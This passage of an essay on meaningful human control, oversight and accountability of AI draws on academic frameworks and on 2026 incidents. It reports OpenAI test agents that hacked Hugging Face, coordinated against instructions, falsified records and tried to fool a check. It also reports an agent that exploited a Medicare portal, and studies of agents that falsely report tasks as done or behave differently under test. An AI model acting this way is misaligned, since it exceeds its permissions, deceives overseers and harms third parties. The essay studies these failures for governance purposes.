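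2. People and AI have compatible representations of the task, its context and each other's limits. If the employer and the program mean different things by "creativity", the program cannot track the employer's reasons.
3. The relevant people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. In short, responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability. A manager who signs off the program's shortlist without assessing anyone has authority but not the ability to use it well.
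4. Explicit links connect the system's actions to people who are aware of their responsibility. People must know that they are responsible when they make a decision, and investigators must be able to work back from an outcome to the decisions that led to it.

In their view, a system that completely lacks any one of these four is not under meaningful human control, but having all four does not guarantee it. Each is a matter of degree, and they do not specify how much is enough in a given setting.

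*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) comes closer to a procedure. The analyst maps everyone who can influence the system, beginning with its user and any remote supervisor, then its designers and the people who train its users, and finally regulators and society. For each, the analyst asks how they exert control, whether they have the knowledge and ability to do so, and how experience leads to better training or changes in the system. This can expose gaps, such as an untrained supervisor. Earlier work on automated driving by Calvert and others produced a numerical score for how far each person in the chain of control can exert meaningful control.

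Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture, because someone must define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. This is a serious limitation, since the map may show a capable person at every point in the chain even when the system responds to none of them.

### An automated car

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a car that can complete whole trips by itself but requires the driver to watch constantly and take over on request. The car doesn't check whether the driver is watching, and the manufacturer's advertising emphasises its autonomy.

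In 2016 a driver died after his car, in autonomous mode, mistook a white truck for part of the sky. Tracking failed because the car missed a fact on which everyone's reasons depended. Tracing can fail in the same way as with the programmers and commanders. The engineers know the car's limits but leave supervision to the driver, who is formally in charge but overestimates the car because she believed its advertising. After a long uneventful trip, she may also be too inattentive to take over, even though she has the authority to do so.

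Manufacturers and regulators can correct most of this with driver training, honest advertising and cameras that check whether the driver is paying attention. The two conditions work well for cars partly because a car has one main task and traffic law provides a largely agreed set of reasons.

### A general-purpose agent with thousands of users

An AI agent that handles correspondence for any subscriber has no such agreed set of reasons to follow. It may work for both a landlord and his tenant, and it cannot fully serve both in a dispute over the rent. The developer's rules, the deployer's instructions and the interests of people who never signed up also count. Someone has to decide which reasons prevail, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their tracking condition does not settle such disagreements.

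When an agent has many users, the understanding that tracing requires is split between each user, who knows her own affairs, and the company, which understands the agent up to a point. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has 10,000 users, handles 50 messages a day for each, and mishandles one message in a thousand. Each user then meets a mistake about once every 20 days and may well take it for a fluke. The company has 500 mistakes a day and could see a pattern in them, but it knows little about how each one affected the user.

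If the agent could only sort messages and draft replies, one product manager could plausibly understand its abilities and the harm it might do, and accept responsibility for it. The same person could hardly do this for an agent that also manages bank accounts and writes software. Tracing therefore gives companies a reason to limit what each product does, although they sell these products largely on their generality.

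### The Hugging Face agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face failed the tracking condition. They acted on what they expected an automated grader to accept rather than on OpenAI's reasons for the test. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task, so they resemble the agoraphobic at her window, who sees a good reason and does not act on it.

Whether the agents met the tracing condition depends on what "in a position to understand" means. OpenAI's engineers took until July to understand the signs they had seen in May. If the condition requires that someone actually understood what the agents could do together, the agents probably failed it. If someone only needed to be able to understand by following up the evidence, several people qualify. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording allows this looser reading, and so does the case of the drunk driver,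 since people at OpenAI had chosen to run the models without their hacking filters.

Someone must also have been able to see that others would hold them responsible. OpenAI as a company surely could. It is less clear that any individual could, because OpenAI has not said who could have overruled its on-call staff. The agents' falsified records also make it harder for investigators to trace the agents' actions to the human decisions behind them.

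Both conditions are necessary, so the failure of tracking alone puts the agents outside meaningful human control. But it would be strange to conclude that nobody at OpenAI was responsible for what the agents did. This counts in favour of Veluwenkamp's repair, which allows makers to remain responsible for a system that fails to track their reasons.

### When nobody understands the system

The tracing condition requires an understanding of an agent's capabilities and effects, which does not have to include its inner workings. Tracing may therefore be possible for advanced AI, even though developers cannot work out an agent's behaviour from the model's internals. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it works, knowing from experience what it did and when it was dangerous.

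Developers can test a model, much as researchers test a drug in a clinical trial, but the results are less dependable because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently. An agent's effects also depend on its tools and on the other agents it meets, so testing one agent at a time would not have revealed what 1,200 of them could do with a shared message board.

When nobody understands a system, tracing can still identify who is responsible, but it no longer shows that anyone is in control. A defender of tracing could appeal again to the drunk driver and argue that a company that knowingly runs a system it does not understand is responsible for that choice. This argument is persuasive, and it would close nearly every responsibility gap. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that there are people able and motivated to prevent harm, as well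 as to identify someone to blame. Someone who knowingly gambles can deserve blame for the outcome without having had control over it.

Baum and colleagues similarly separate responsibility from control over each action. Under what they call "strict moral answerability", the person who deploys an agent must justify how she instructed and supervised it, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. She owes others this explanation even if she was not at fault and deserves no blame. The group leader has to answer for the neglected students even though she never saw the individual refusals.

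Baum and colleagues do not think that answering afterwards makes every deployment acceptable. They would postpone deploying a high-risk agent until people can express their reasons to it, inspect what it does and correct it, rather than relax these requirements. They cite a study of agents in live use that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported tasks as complete when they were not. Applied consistently, their rule could keep many current agents out of high-risk work. That is a considerable restriction, but it seems justified where the people harmed had no say in the decision, as at Hugging Face.

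## What oversight is and when it works

Human oversight is the usual term in laws and company policies for people inspecting and correcting what an AI system does. These documents often use it interchangeably with control, but Manheim and Homewood argue for distinguishing the two.

In their terms, control is operational. It acts before or while a system runs and aims to prevent failures. Sandboxes, fixed limits, approval steps and off switches are forms of control. Oversight takes place after the event or at the level of management and governance. It aims to find failures, repair the damage and give people reasons to prevent further failures. A company board, for example, oversees its chief executive when it reads her reports and controls her when it blocks a merger she wants.

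### Kinds of oversight

Manheim and Homewood call oversight active when people watch or test the system themselves, and passive when they step in only after an alert, a complaint or an accident. They also classify oversight by how it deals with failures.

| Kind of oversight | Example |
|---|---|
| Active, preventive | A red team attacks a model before release to find its weaknesses |
| Passive, preventive | An anomaly detector alerts an engineer, who can then stop the system |
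| Active, remedial | An inspector watches a production line and removes faulty goods |
| Passive, remedial | A bank discovers a fraudulent payment and reverses it |
| Passive, anticipatory | A company takes more care because it expects to pay for any harm |
| Passive, non-reactive | Staff report a near miss so that other teams can learn from it |

These kinds overlap. Liability is remedial for a victim who receives compensation, and anticipatory for a company that wants to avoid paying it. Overseers watch and judge a system, while control changes what the system does. This separates oversight from control more clearly than timing alone, because active oversight often happens while the system is running.

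Manheim and Homewood add that preventive oversight works only if it leads to control. A red team that gets a model to write malware has prevented nothing until somebody retrains the model, filters its output or cancels the release. The alert at OpenAI on 27 June likewise prevented nothing, because the responders let the run continue.

Oversight after the event can still help a company avoid repeating a failure and warn other firms. But someone has to detect the failure, and firms have an incentive not to look too hard for their own. Manheim and Homewood also consider it insufficient for preventing loss of control, because a review cannot reverse every kind of damage.

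### The factory inspector

Manheim and Homewood test their boundary between oversight and control on an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. If we treat the line and the inspector as separate, the line runs by itself and the inspector oversees it, correcting its mistakes afterwards. If we treat them as a single system whose output is whatever leaves the factory, the inspector is part of that system and her rejections are a form of control. The factory is the same under both descriptions. Manheim and Homewood let management choose between them, but warn that the choice can affect how people run the system.

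Suppose the line makes 10,000 parts a day, 2% of them are faulty, and the inspector catches 90% of the faults. If managers treat the line and the inspector as a single system, it ships 20 faulty parts a day, and they should stop the line whenever she is ill because 200 would otherwise get out. But this view makes it easy to overlook how bad the line is. Judging the line separately shows 200 failures a day that somebody ought to fix at the source, though managers may then forget how much they depend on the inspector.

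The customer cares only whether the inspection comes before the lorry leaves, and that seems the right place to draw the line between control and oversight for AI too. A person who approves each email an agent drafts, like the inspector, controls what goes out. If the agent sends the emails itself and she reads copies in the evening, her review is oversight however we define the system, because she sees a bad email too late to stop it, though she may be able to apologise for it.

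### In, on and over the loop

Engineers often describe supervision by where a person stands in relation to the loop in which a system takes in information, decides and acts.

- With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's input or approval before it acts.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Pilots supervise automatic flight guidance this way, within set limits of altitude, speed and weather.
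- With a human over the loop (Manheim and Homewood say "above"), people set the policy the system runs under, decide which cases it must refer upwards, and widen or narrow its freedom as it runs.
- With a human after the loop, someone reviews what the system has done.

Manheim and Homewood point out that some systems put a human in the loop only as a formality, although this sounds like the safest arrangement. People on the loop can tire of alerts or fail to recognise an error. Even a programmer watching closely often cannot tell what a code change will do in a large system, so Manheim and Homewood consider real-time oversight of such changes meaningless and recommend tests or formal guarantees. People over the loop may respond too late, because institutions change their policies slowly.

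Loop models also tend to neglect understanding. The military strategist John Boyd divided decisions into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and put most of the complexity into orienting, or working out what the observations mean. Manheim and Homewood complain that people who classify systems by their level of autonomy concentrate on who decides and who acts. OpenAI's responders observed the message board and made a decision about it, but they went wrong at the orienting step.

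Agents make it harder to say whether a person is in, on or after the loop. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser and lets the user take over at any point. The user can be on the loop for one purchase and after it for the next, depending on whether she was watching. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an agent may return control to its user only after it has begun or finished a consequential action, and may continue after the user tries to interrupt it.

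*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's finished work does not reliably catch its errors. Testing beforehand can't make up for this, because developers build agents to be flexible and so cannot list everything an agent might do. The paper concludes that people must assess agents while they are running. The reasoning is sound, but assessing a running agent is the most demanding of these checks and leaves people the least time.

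### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires human oversight of what the Act calls high-risk AI systems. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) summarises the stated aim as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

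Under the Act, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also remain aware that people tend to trust automated systems too much. A separate article requires deployers to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act calls all of this oversight, but several of these powers, including the ability to stop the system, are control as Manheim and Homewood define it. They also criticise the Act for leaving standards bodies to work out what meaningful oversight is.

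A system is high-risk because of its use, regardless of how powerful its model is. There are two groups of high-risk systems. The first is stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The second is AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

The European Commission expected these rules to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the system. Six days before the earlier date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 and AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed obligations and says the delay gives authorities time to finish the standards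 and guidance.

Providers therefore do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. Even once it applies, it will not cover cases like OpenAI's hacking tests, because the listed uses do not include internal evaluations of a model. The Act's separate obligations for general-purpose models already apply.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues ask what makes oversight effective, and start from its main purpose, which is to reduce risk. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she has

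- causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects,
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk,
- self-control, meaning that she can decide on an action and carry it out, and
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly.

An overseer has no causal power if her stop button is not connected to anything. She loses self-control if her job is too uneventful for any normal person to stay focused, as watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be. And if a company asks its recruitment manager both to check an AI system for unfairness and to invite only the strongest candidates, she may leave an unfair shortlist uncorrected because correcting it would bring in people who look weaker on paper.

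In this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. This is close to the tracing condition but adds a requirement about motive. A commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon is responsible for the attack, but he is not an effective overseer of it because he lacks fitting intentions.

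Strengthening one condition can weaken another. Sterz and colleagues expect people who must account for their decisions to pay more attention. But if overseers have to file a report every time they override the system, some will let a doubtful output pass to avoid filing one. Power and knowledge also seem to be connected in people's minds. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one.

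Epistemic access is particularly hard to get with advanced AI. In an online discussion of his paper, Manheim says that for the most advanced models, nobody can list the possible failures clearly enough for an observer to tell whether something is a failure. He adds that almost nobody oversees any AI application well enough to meet the paper's standard, or at least nobody explains how they do it.

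Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because it depends on the setting. Their conditions also describe one person at a time, whereas oversight in a large organisation involves many people who each see a part. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for this kind of oversight, with at least three layers around the task that the AI performs. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, these layers could work as follows.

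1. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report.
2. In systemic oversight, a designer follows the results over many patients, notices that accuracy is slipping and retrains the system.
3. In compliance oversight, an official checks that the hospital meets its legal and contractual duties and can order changes if it does not.

People in every layer monitor what is happening, assess the risk, decide and intervene. To monitor well, they must get the right information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority and skill to act, and an action that is still practical. Someone who cannot deal with a problem in their own layer should pass it to another layer. Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on four cases, including a hiring system with two official overseers. Writing down the roles exposed a risk that responsibility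 would be diffused between them.

Under this framework, OpenAI's mistake on 27 June looks like a failure to pass a problem on. The responders treated the message board as a question about whether one run should continue, but agents that should have worked separately were cooperating, which was a problem for whoever was responsible for the whole training and testing system. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" more broadly than Manheim and Homewood do, since their real-time layer includes stopping an output before it does harm. They also judge oversight's effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. That is a better test than whether a capable, well-meaning person is in place, because such people miss a great deal.

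### How well people catch AI errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, and others insisted that officials keep their discretion. He found little evidence to support these policies, and the vast majority of research suggested that people could not reliably protect the public from an algorithm's errors and biases. Green also argued that such policies do harm by creating a false sense of security and making vendors and policymakers less accountable for the algorithms they sell and adopt.

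In 2019 he and Yiling Chen ran one of these experiments, asking online workers to predict how risky it would be to release criminal defendants before trial. People who saw an algorithm's risk score still made worse predictions than the algorithm did alone, and they could not tell how accurate it was. Seeing the scores also led them to rate Black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky. Gaube and colleagues cite the study as evidence that human oversight can introduce its own biases.

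Overseeing an agent can mean checking finished work that looks convincing, rather than a single number such as a risk score. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks, in two rounds of three, with a coding agent that edited the file directly. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one that failed the supplied tests, and one that passed them but broke a less obvious requirement (a silent defect). Participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent before submitting the solution.

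In the first round, participants fixed 10 of the 36 silent defects, or 28%. After the researchers showed them how their solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35, or 51%, in the second round. The feedback probably helped, although practice may have contributed. Their confidence hardly changed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer who asks reviewers whether they are sure will therefore learn very little.

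Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference may be the time it took to make the repair, so it may not mean that people need more time.

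Seeing the agent fail made participants more careful for a while. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, and the difference could shrink in a larger study. It does fit the researchers' earlier interviews, in which one of 12 people said he checked the AI's work at first and stopped once he knew it was doing a good job. Better agents fail visibly less often, so their users go longer without a reminder to check.

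Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied how people experience overseeing AI in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. In four workshops, they asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, which allows less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants still tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. This shows that conscientious people readily adopt a method that cannot work in the time available, though the study was not designed to measure how many errors they caught.

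Other research is more encouraging. Sterz and colleagues point to cases in which human operators did find errors in automated systems, though they describe the overall evidence as mixed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most of this evidence comes from controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work. A programmer on the job knows the code better than a laboratory volunteer and has more to lose if it fails, but she also has deadlines and other work, so it isn't clear that she would catch more errors.

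### The capacity problem

Dissanayake and colleagues' participants each had one agent to check. In July, the agents on OpenAI's main message board exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each,

70,000 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 1,170 hours

That is 29 weeks of full-time work for one person. If the messages had arrived evenly over five days, keeping up would have required ten people reading at all times, or about thirty people in eight-hour shifts. A minute is probably too little for a file of computer code, and the figure leaves out the transcripts of the agents' own runs. A team even a day behind in its reading would have missed the agents' entire advance through Hugging Face's systems, which took under 13 hours.

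Reading a random sample of messages is enough to learn how a group of agents usually behaves, but it can easily miss a rare, serious act. A 1% sample would contain 700 messages, which one person could read in under 12 hours. If one message in a hundred reveals a problem, the chance that the sample misses every such message is less than one in a thousand. But if only ten of the 70,000 messages matter, for instance because they contain stolen passwords, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

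In July the evidence was common, since any one message showed that agents were communicating when they should have been working separately. OpenAI's staff had already noticed this, so just reading more would not have helped them much.

Software can select what people look at. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one member, the software decides, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. On some tasks this is more accurate than letting people choose freely. It suits problems with a fixed list of possible answers, such as classifying an image, and would be hard to apply to an agent that can do almost anything.

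The usual proposal for overseeing agents is a second AI system that reads everything and flags whatever looks suspicious. Suppose this monitor catches nine of the ten important messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would receive about 709 messages, including the nine important ones, and could read them in about a day instead of 29 weeks. But they would see nearly 80 false alarms for every real one, and people who face that many false alarms soon expect the next one to be false. The monitor could also be much less reliable, as GPT-5.6 Sol often was in the July investigation. Gaube and colleagues also warn that attackers may target the oversight system itself.

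Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure for cases where nothing better exists, which is to multiply coverage, detection and remediation. If triage puts 90% of harmful actions in front of a person, she recognises half of those, and her company can stop or repair 60% of the ones she recognises, then

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27

and oversight deals with 27% of the harm. Perfect triage would raise this only to 30%. These figures are invented, but a detection rate of one half is close to what participants achieved in the better of Dissanayake and colleagues' two rounds. Companies that invest only in monitoring software may therefore gain less than they expect.

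Better-designed jobs could help overseers catch more errors. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops preferred to learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses and to concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted, among other things, a clear role and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues used research on job satisfaction to set out twelve considerations for designing overseers' software. The advice is sensible, but the workshops did not test whether people who use such software catch more errors.

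Sterz and colleagues recommend training in which overseers practise on deliberate errors. They also suggest that overseers form their own opinion before they see the AI's answer, so that it doesn't influence them. That would probably work for a judge who considers a few cases a day. But someone overseeing an agent would have to do the agent's work first, which would remove most of the reason for using the agent. Companies could instead insert known errors into the agent's output to keep reviewers alert. They would have to do so often if alertness fades as quickly as it seemed to in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

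People who leave the work to AI also get less practice at it, and Gaube and colleagues warn that this can erode the expertise that oversight depends on. Keeping experts in practice costs money, which a company that adopted AI to save labour will be reluctant to spend.

Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, and that these systems may need guardrails and containment, which are forms of control, before they are deployed. In OpenAI's case, if the software-package service had been read-only, the agents could not have written their first note on it.

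## What accountability is and how it differs from control and oversight

Accountability requires people to explain their actions, although companies and governments often use the word to mean little more than good conduct. Making the software-package service read-only would have stopped agents from writing to it, but it would not have required anyone at OpenAI to explain why they had been able to.

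In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the popular idea of accountability, which Bovens compares to a "dustbin filled with good intentions". A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a manager or a journalist. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition works equally well for companies.

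This definition excludes much of what is often called accountability. A developer that publishes a long safety report is being transparent, but it is accountable only if a specific body examines the report and can question the developer about it. Consulting the public before a release doesn't count, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. An explanation that the actor was free to withhold doesn't count either.

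In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people admire in a leader who behaves responsibly. A chief executive who promises to be accountable for AI may well have the virtue. Whether the mechanism exists depends on who can question her and what happens if her answers are poor.

### Answerability, liability and blame

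Answerability is the duty to explain. Some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability, but Bovens insists that the actor must also face possible consequences, because otherwise it is just supplying information. The forum does not have to impose these consequences itself. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but they can expose bad management and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Consequences can also be informal, such as having to explain a failure in front of television cameras, and they can be positive if the forum approves of what the actor did.

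This definition is rather broad, because if embarrassment counts as a consequence, almost any company that a newspaper can criticise is accountable to some extent. It therefore matters how serious the consequences are and how likely the forum is to impose them.

Liability, a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, is one possible consequence of being held accountable, but either can occur without the other. For instance, a company can be liable but avoid accountability if its insurer settles a claim on condition that nobody discusses what happened, while a minister who resigns after hostile questioning has been held accountable with no legal liability.

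Blame is a judgement that someone did wrong, and people can blame a person without hearing her side. When she is held accountable, she has the chance to explain herself to a forum, which may conclude that she did nothing wrong. Accountability is therefore possible even in a responsibility gap.

### Having one without the others

Bovens calls accountability a form of control, because people who expect to have to explain themselves tend to behave differently. He uses "control" for any power over conduct, including orders, laws and financial incentives. If control means stepping in while the outcome can still change, accountability comes too late for the current case and can only improve later ones. Oversight supplies many of the facts needed by a forum, the body that hears the explanation, but an overseer may have no right to an explanation.

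An organisation can have any one or two of the three without the rest, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Control | Oversight | Accountability | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator must answer to an inquiry for a system she could neither follow nor stop | No | No | Yes | The harm occurs, and occurs again because the designers never had to explain themselves |
| An executive has a working off switch, reads no reports and answers to nobody | Yes | No | No | He overlooks harm, or tolerates it because the system is profitable |
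| An outside evaluator sees everything but can stop nothing | No | Yes | No | The company ignores her warning |
| A security team watches its agents and can halt them, but no outsider can question its choices | Yes | Yes | No | The team takes risks at other people's expense |
| A safety officer reads every log and answers to the board, but only the sales director can delay a release | No | Yes | Yes | She explains afterwards why she could not prevent what she saw coming |
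| A chief executive can halt any run and answers to parliament, but nobody sends him the alerts | Yes | No | Yes | He learns of the harm from the news |

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the operator's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person closest to an automated system may take the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The driver who has to supervise an automated car is at obvious risk of this. If the carmaker merely names her in a press statement, she is blamed without being held accountable, because nobody has to listen to her explanation.

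OpenAI's on-call staff were not quite in this position on 27 June, since they could have ended the run. But if an inquiry examined only their actions, the people who decided what they should know about the message board would never have to explain that decision.

During the week that followed, OpenAI looked most like the security team in the fourth row, because no outside body knew enough to question its choices.

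### The Medicare portal

OpenAI did face a forum's questions about another of its agents. In June 2026 it assigned an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

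The agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, created a small test file on the server, and retrieved non-public statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. This happened on 18 June in the United States, or 19 June in Australia.

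| Australian date | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |
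| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary committee | 109 |

Nobody exercised control in time, and oversight came only afterwards, when OpenAI reviewed billions of old training and evaluation runs. Anyone else could also have used the flaw in the portal during the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email.

In Bovens's terms, the actor was OpenAI and the forum was the Australian parliament's joint select committee on AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney and apologised. He explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that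 the government might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

Committee members asked why OpenAI had written to a generic inbox instead of contacting ministers. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon replied, "I think people were thinking about this as a technical situation," and added that this was not good enough. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

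Altman's absence mattered because members could not ask him in person whether he already knew about the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister. That meeting took place about a week before the email, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* on the news aggregator HeadTopics.

The consequences for OpenAI have been informal so far. It apologised publicly and set up an Australian task force. It also began monitoring models in real time during training. OpenAI reported another intrusion to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, a real improvement on the earlier 83 days, and Kwon credited the monitoring for this.

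Legal consequences look unlikely. Australia's federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law, but Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), citing the Associated Press, says this is unclear.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Prime Minister Albanese said that companies would have to report AI incidents, but the recommendation only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). For now, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie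 zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

The hearing therefore only barely meets Bovens's definition, because OpenAI had to face questions only after it had chosen to report itself. Harsher penalties alone could make that choice less likely. Suppose a company that conceals a breach has a 5% chance of being caught and having to pay $100 million. Concealment then costs it $5 million on average, so a company that cares only about money will report only if the resulting fines, lawsuits and bad publicity would cost it less than that. Presumably for this reason, the Australian plans would give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. OpenAI reported without such a rule, so money is not the only consideration.

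The Australian government also had its own conduct to explain. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours. Staff rated the incident "low" in impact. Before the breach became public, the agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement.

These details are public because Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents and the responsible minister released them on 23 November. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government has withheld the full report of its review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Services Australia was one of the agencies that carried out the review. Security may justify keeping some of the report secret, but without the full report, parliament is less able to judge the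 government than the government was to judge OpenAI.

### "Rogue" agents and human choices

Albanese told reporters that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. An OpenAI spokesperson said that "our models took actions we did not intend". Both statements describe the AI system as the one that acted.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that this way of talking hides the people who build and release AI. He objects in particular to the definition of AI in the UN panel's *Preliminary Report*. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and being "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU AI Act brought back the reference to design, but the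 panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither design nor objectives.

Salvaggio also rejects the panel's statement that chatbots "developed sycophancy", a tendency to flatter their users. Companies strengthened this tendency by training the chatbots on human feedback, and executives then released them. He would apply the same reasoning to the panel co-chairs' claim that humans "do not control these systems".

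This is largely right as an argument about accountability, because a forum can question only people and organisations. If a committee asks why the agent entered the portal, OpenAI can reply that the agent did something unintended. But if members ask why OpenAI let a model without its usual safeguards use the internet, and why nobody was monitoring it live, the company has to explain its own decisions.

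Without being told to, OpenAI's agents tried in July to fool a check that the company had never installed. Salvaggio therefore goes too far when he says that models did not learn to lie and that developers' prompts allowed for it. To prevent similar deception, engineers need to know what the agents did as well as who launched them.

People can also talk about losing control without hiding the human choices involved. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations in which nobody is in a position to refuse give control away "one delegation at a time". On this view, loss of control results from a series of human decisions, and a forum can ask about each of them. The Australian review's proposed "failure to prevent" offence has a similar logic. A developer would be guilty if its AI model engaged in harmful conduct and the developer had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

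### A named person on every consequential decision

When Kwon said that "people" had treated the breach as a technical matter, he did not say which people. So many people contribute to an organisation's actions that outsiders struggle to tell who should answer for them, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its most senior official, or every member equally, or each person according to what they did. Bovens considers the last the most morally adequate, but it requires the forum to find out what each person did.

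Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record that would tell it. Their paper is a preprint, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. They want every consequential decision about an AI system to have a named owner and a record of

- who supplied the evidence,
- who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said,
- who made the decision,
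- whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and
- what happened afterwards.

Under this scheme, an independent supervisor would read the whole record and could also halt certain actions. The public would see a summary giving the owner's name, whether anyone had objected, and the outcome. The names of objectors would stay confidential so that junior staff could object safely. The record would include the name of anyone who overrode a warning.

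If OpenAI had kept such a record in August, it would have named the person who chose to wait before telling Australia and shown whether a colleague had argued against waiting. The entry on whether anyone could still undo the decision might have helped most, because it would have reminded that person that the portal was open to other attackers every day she waited.

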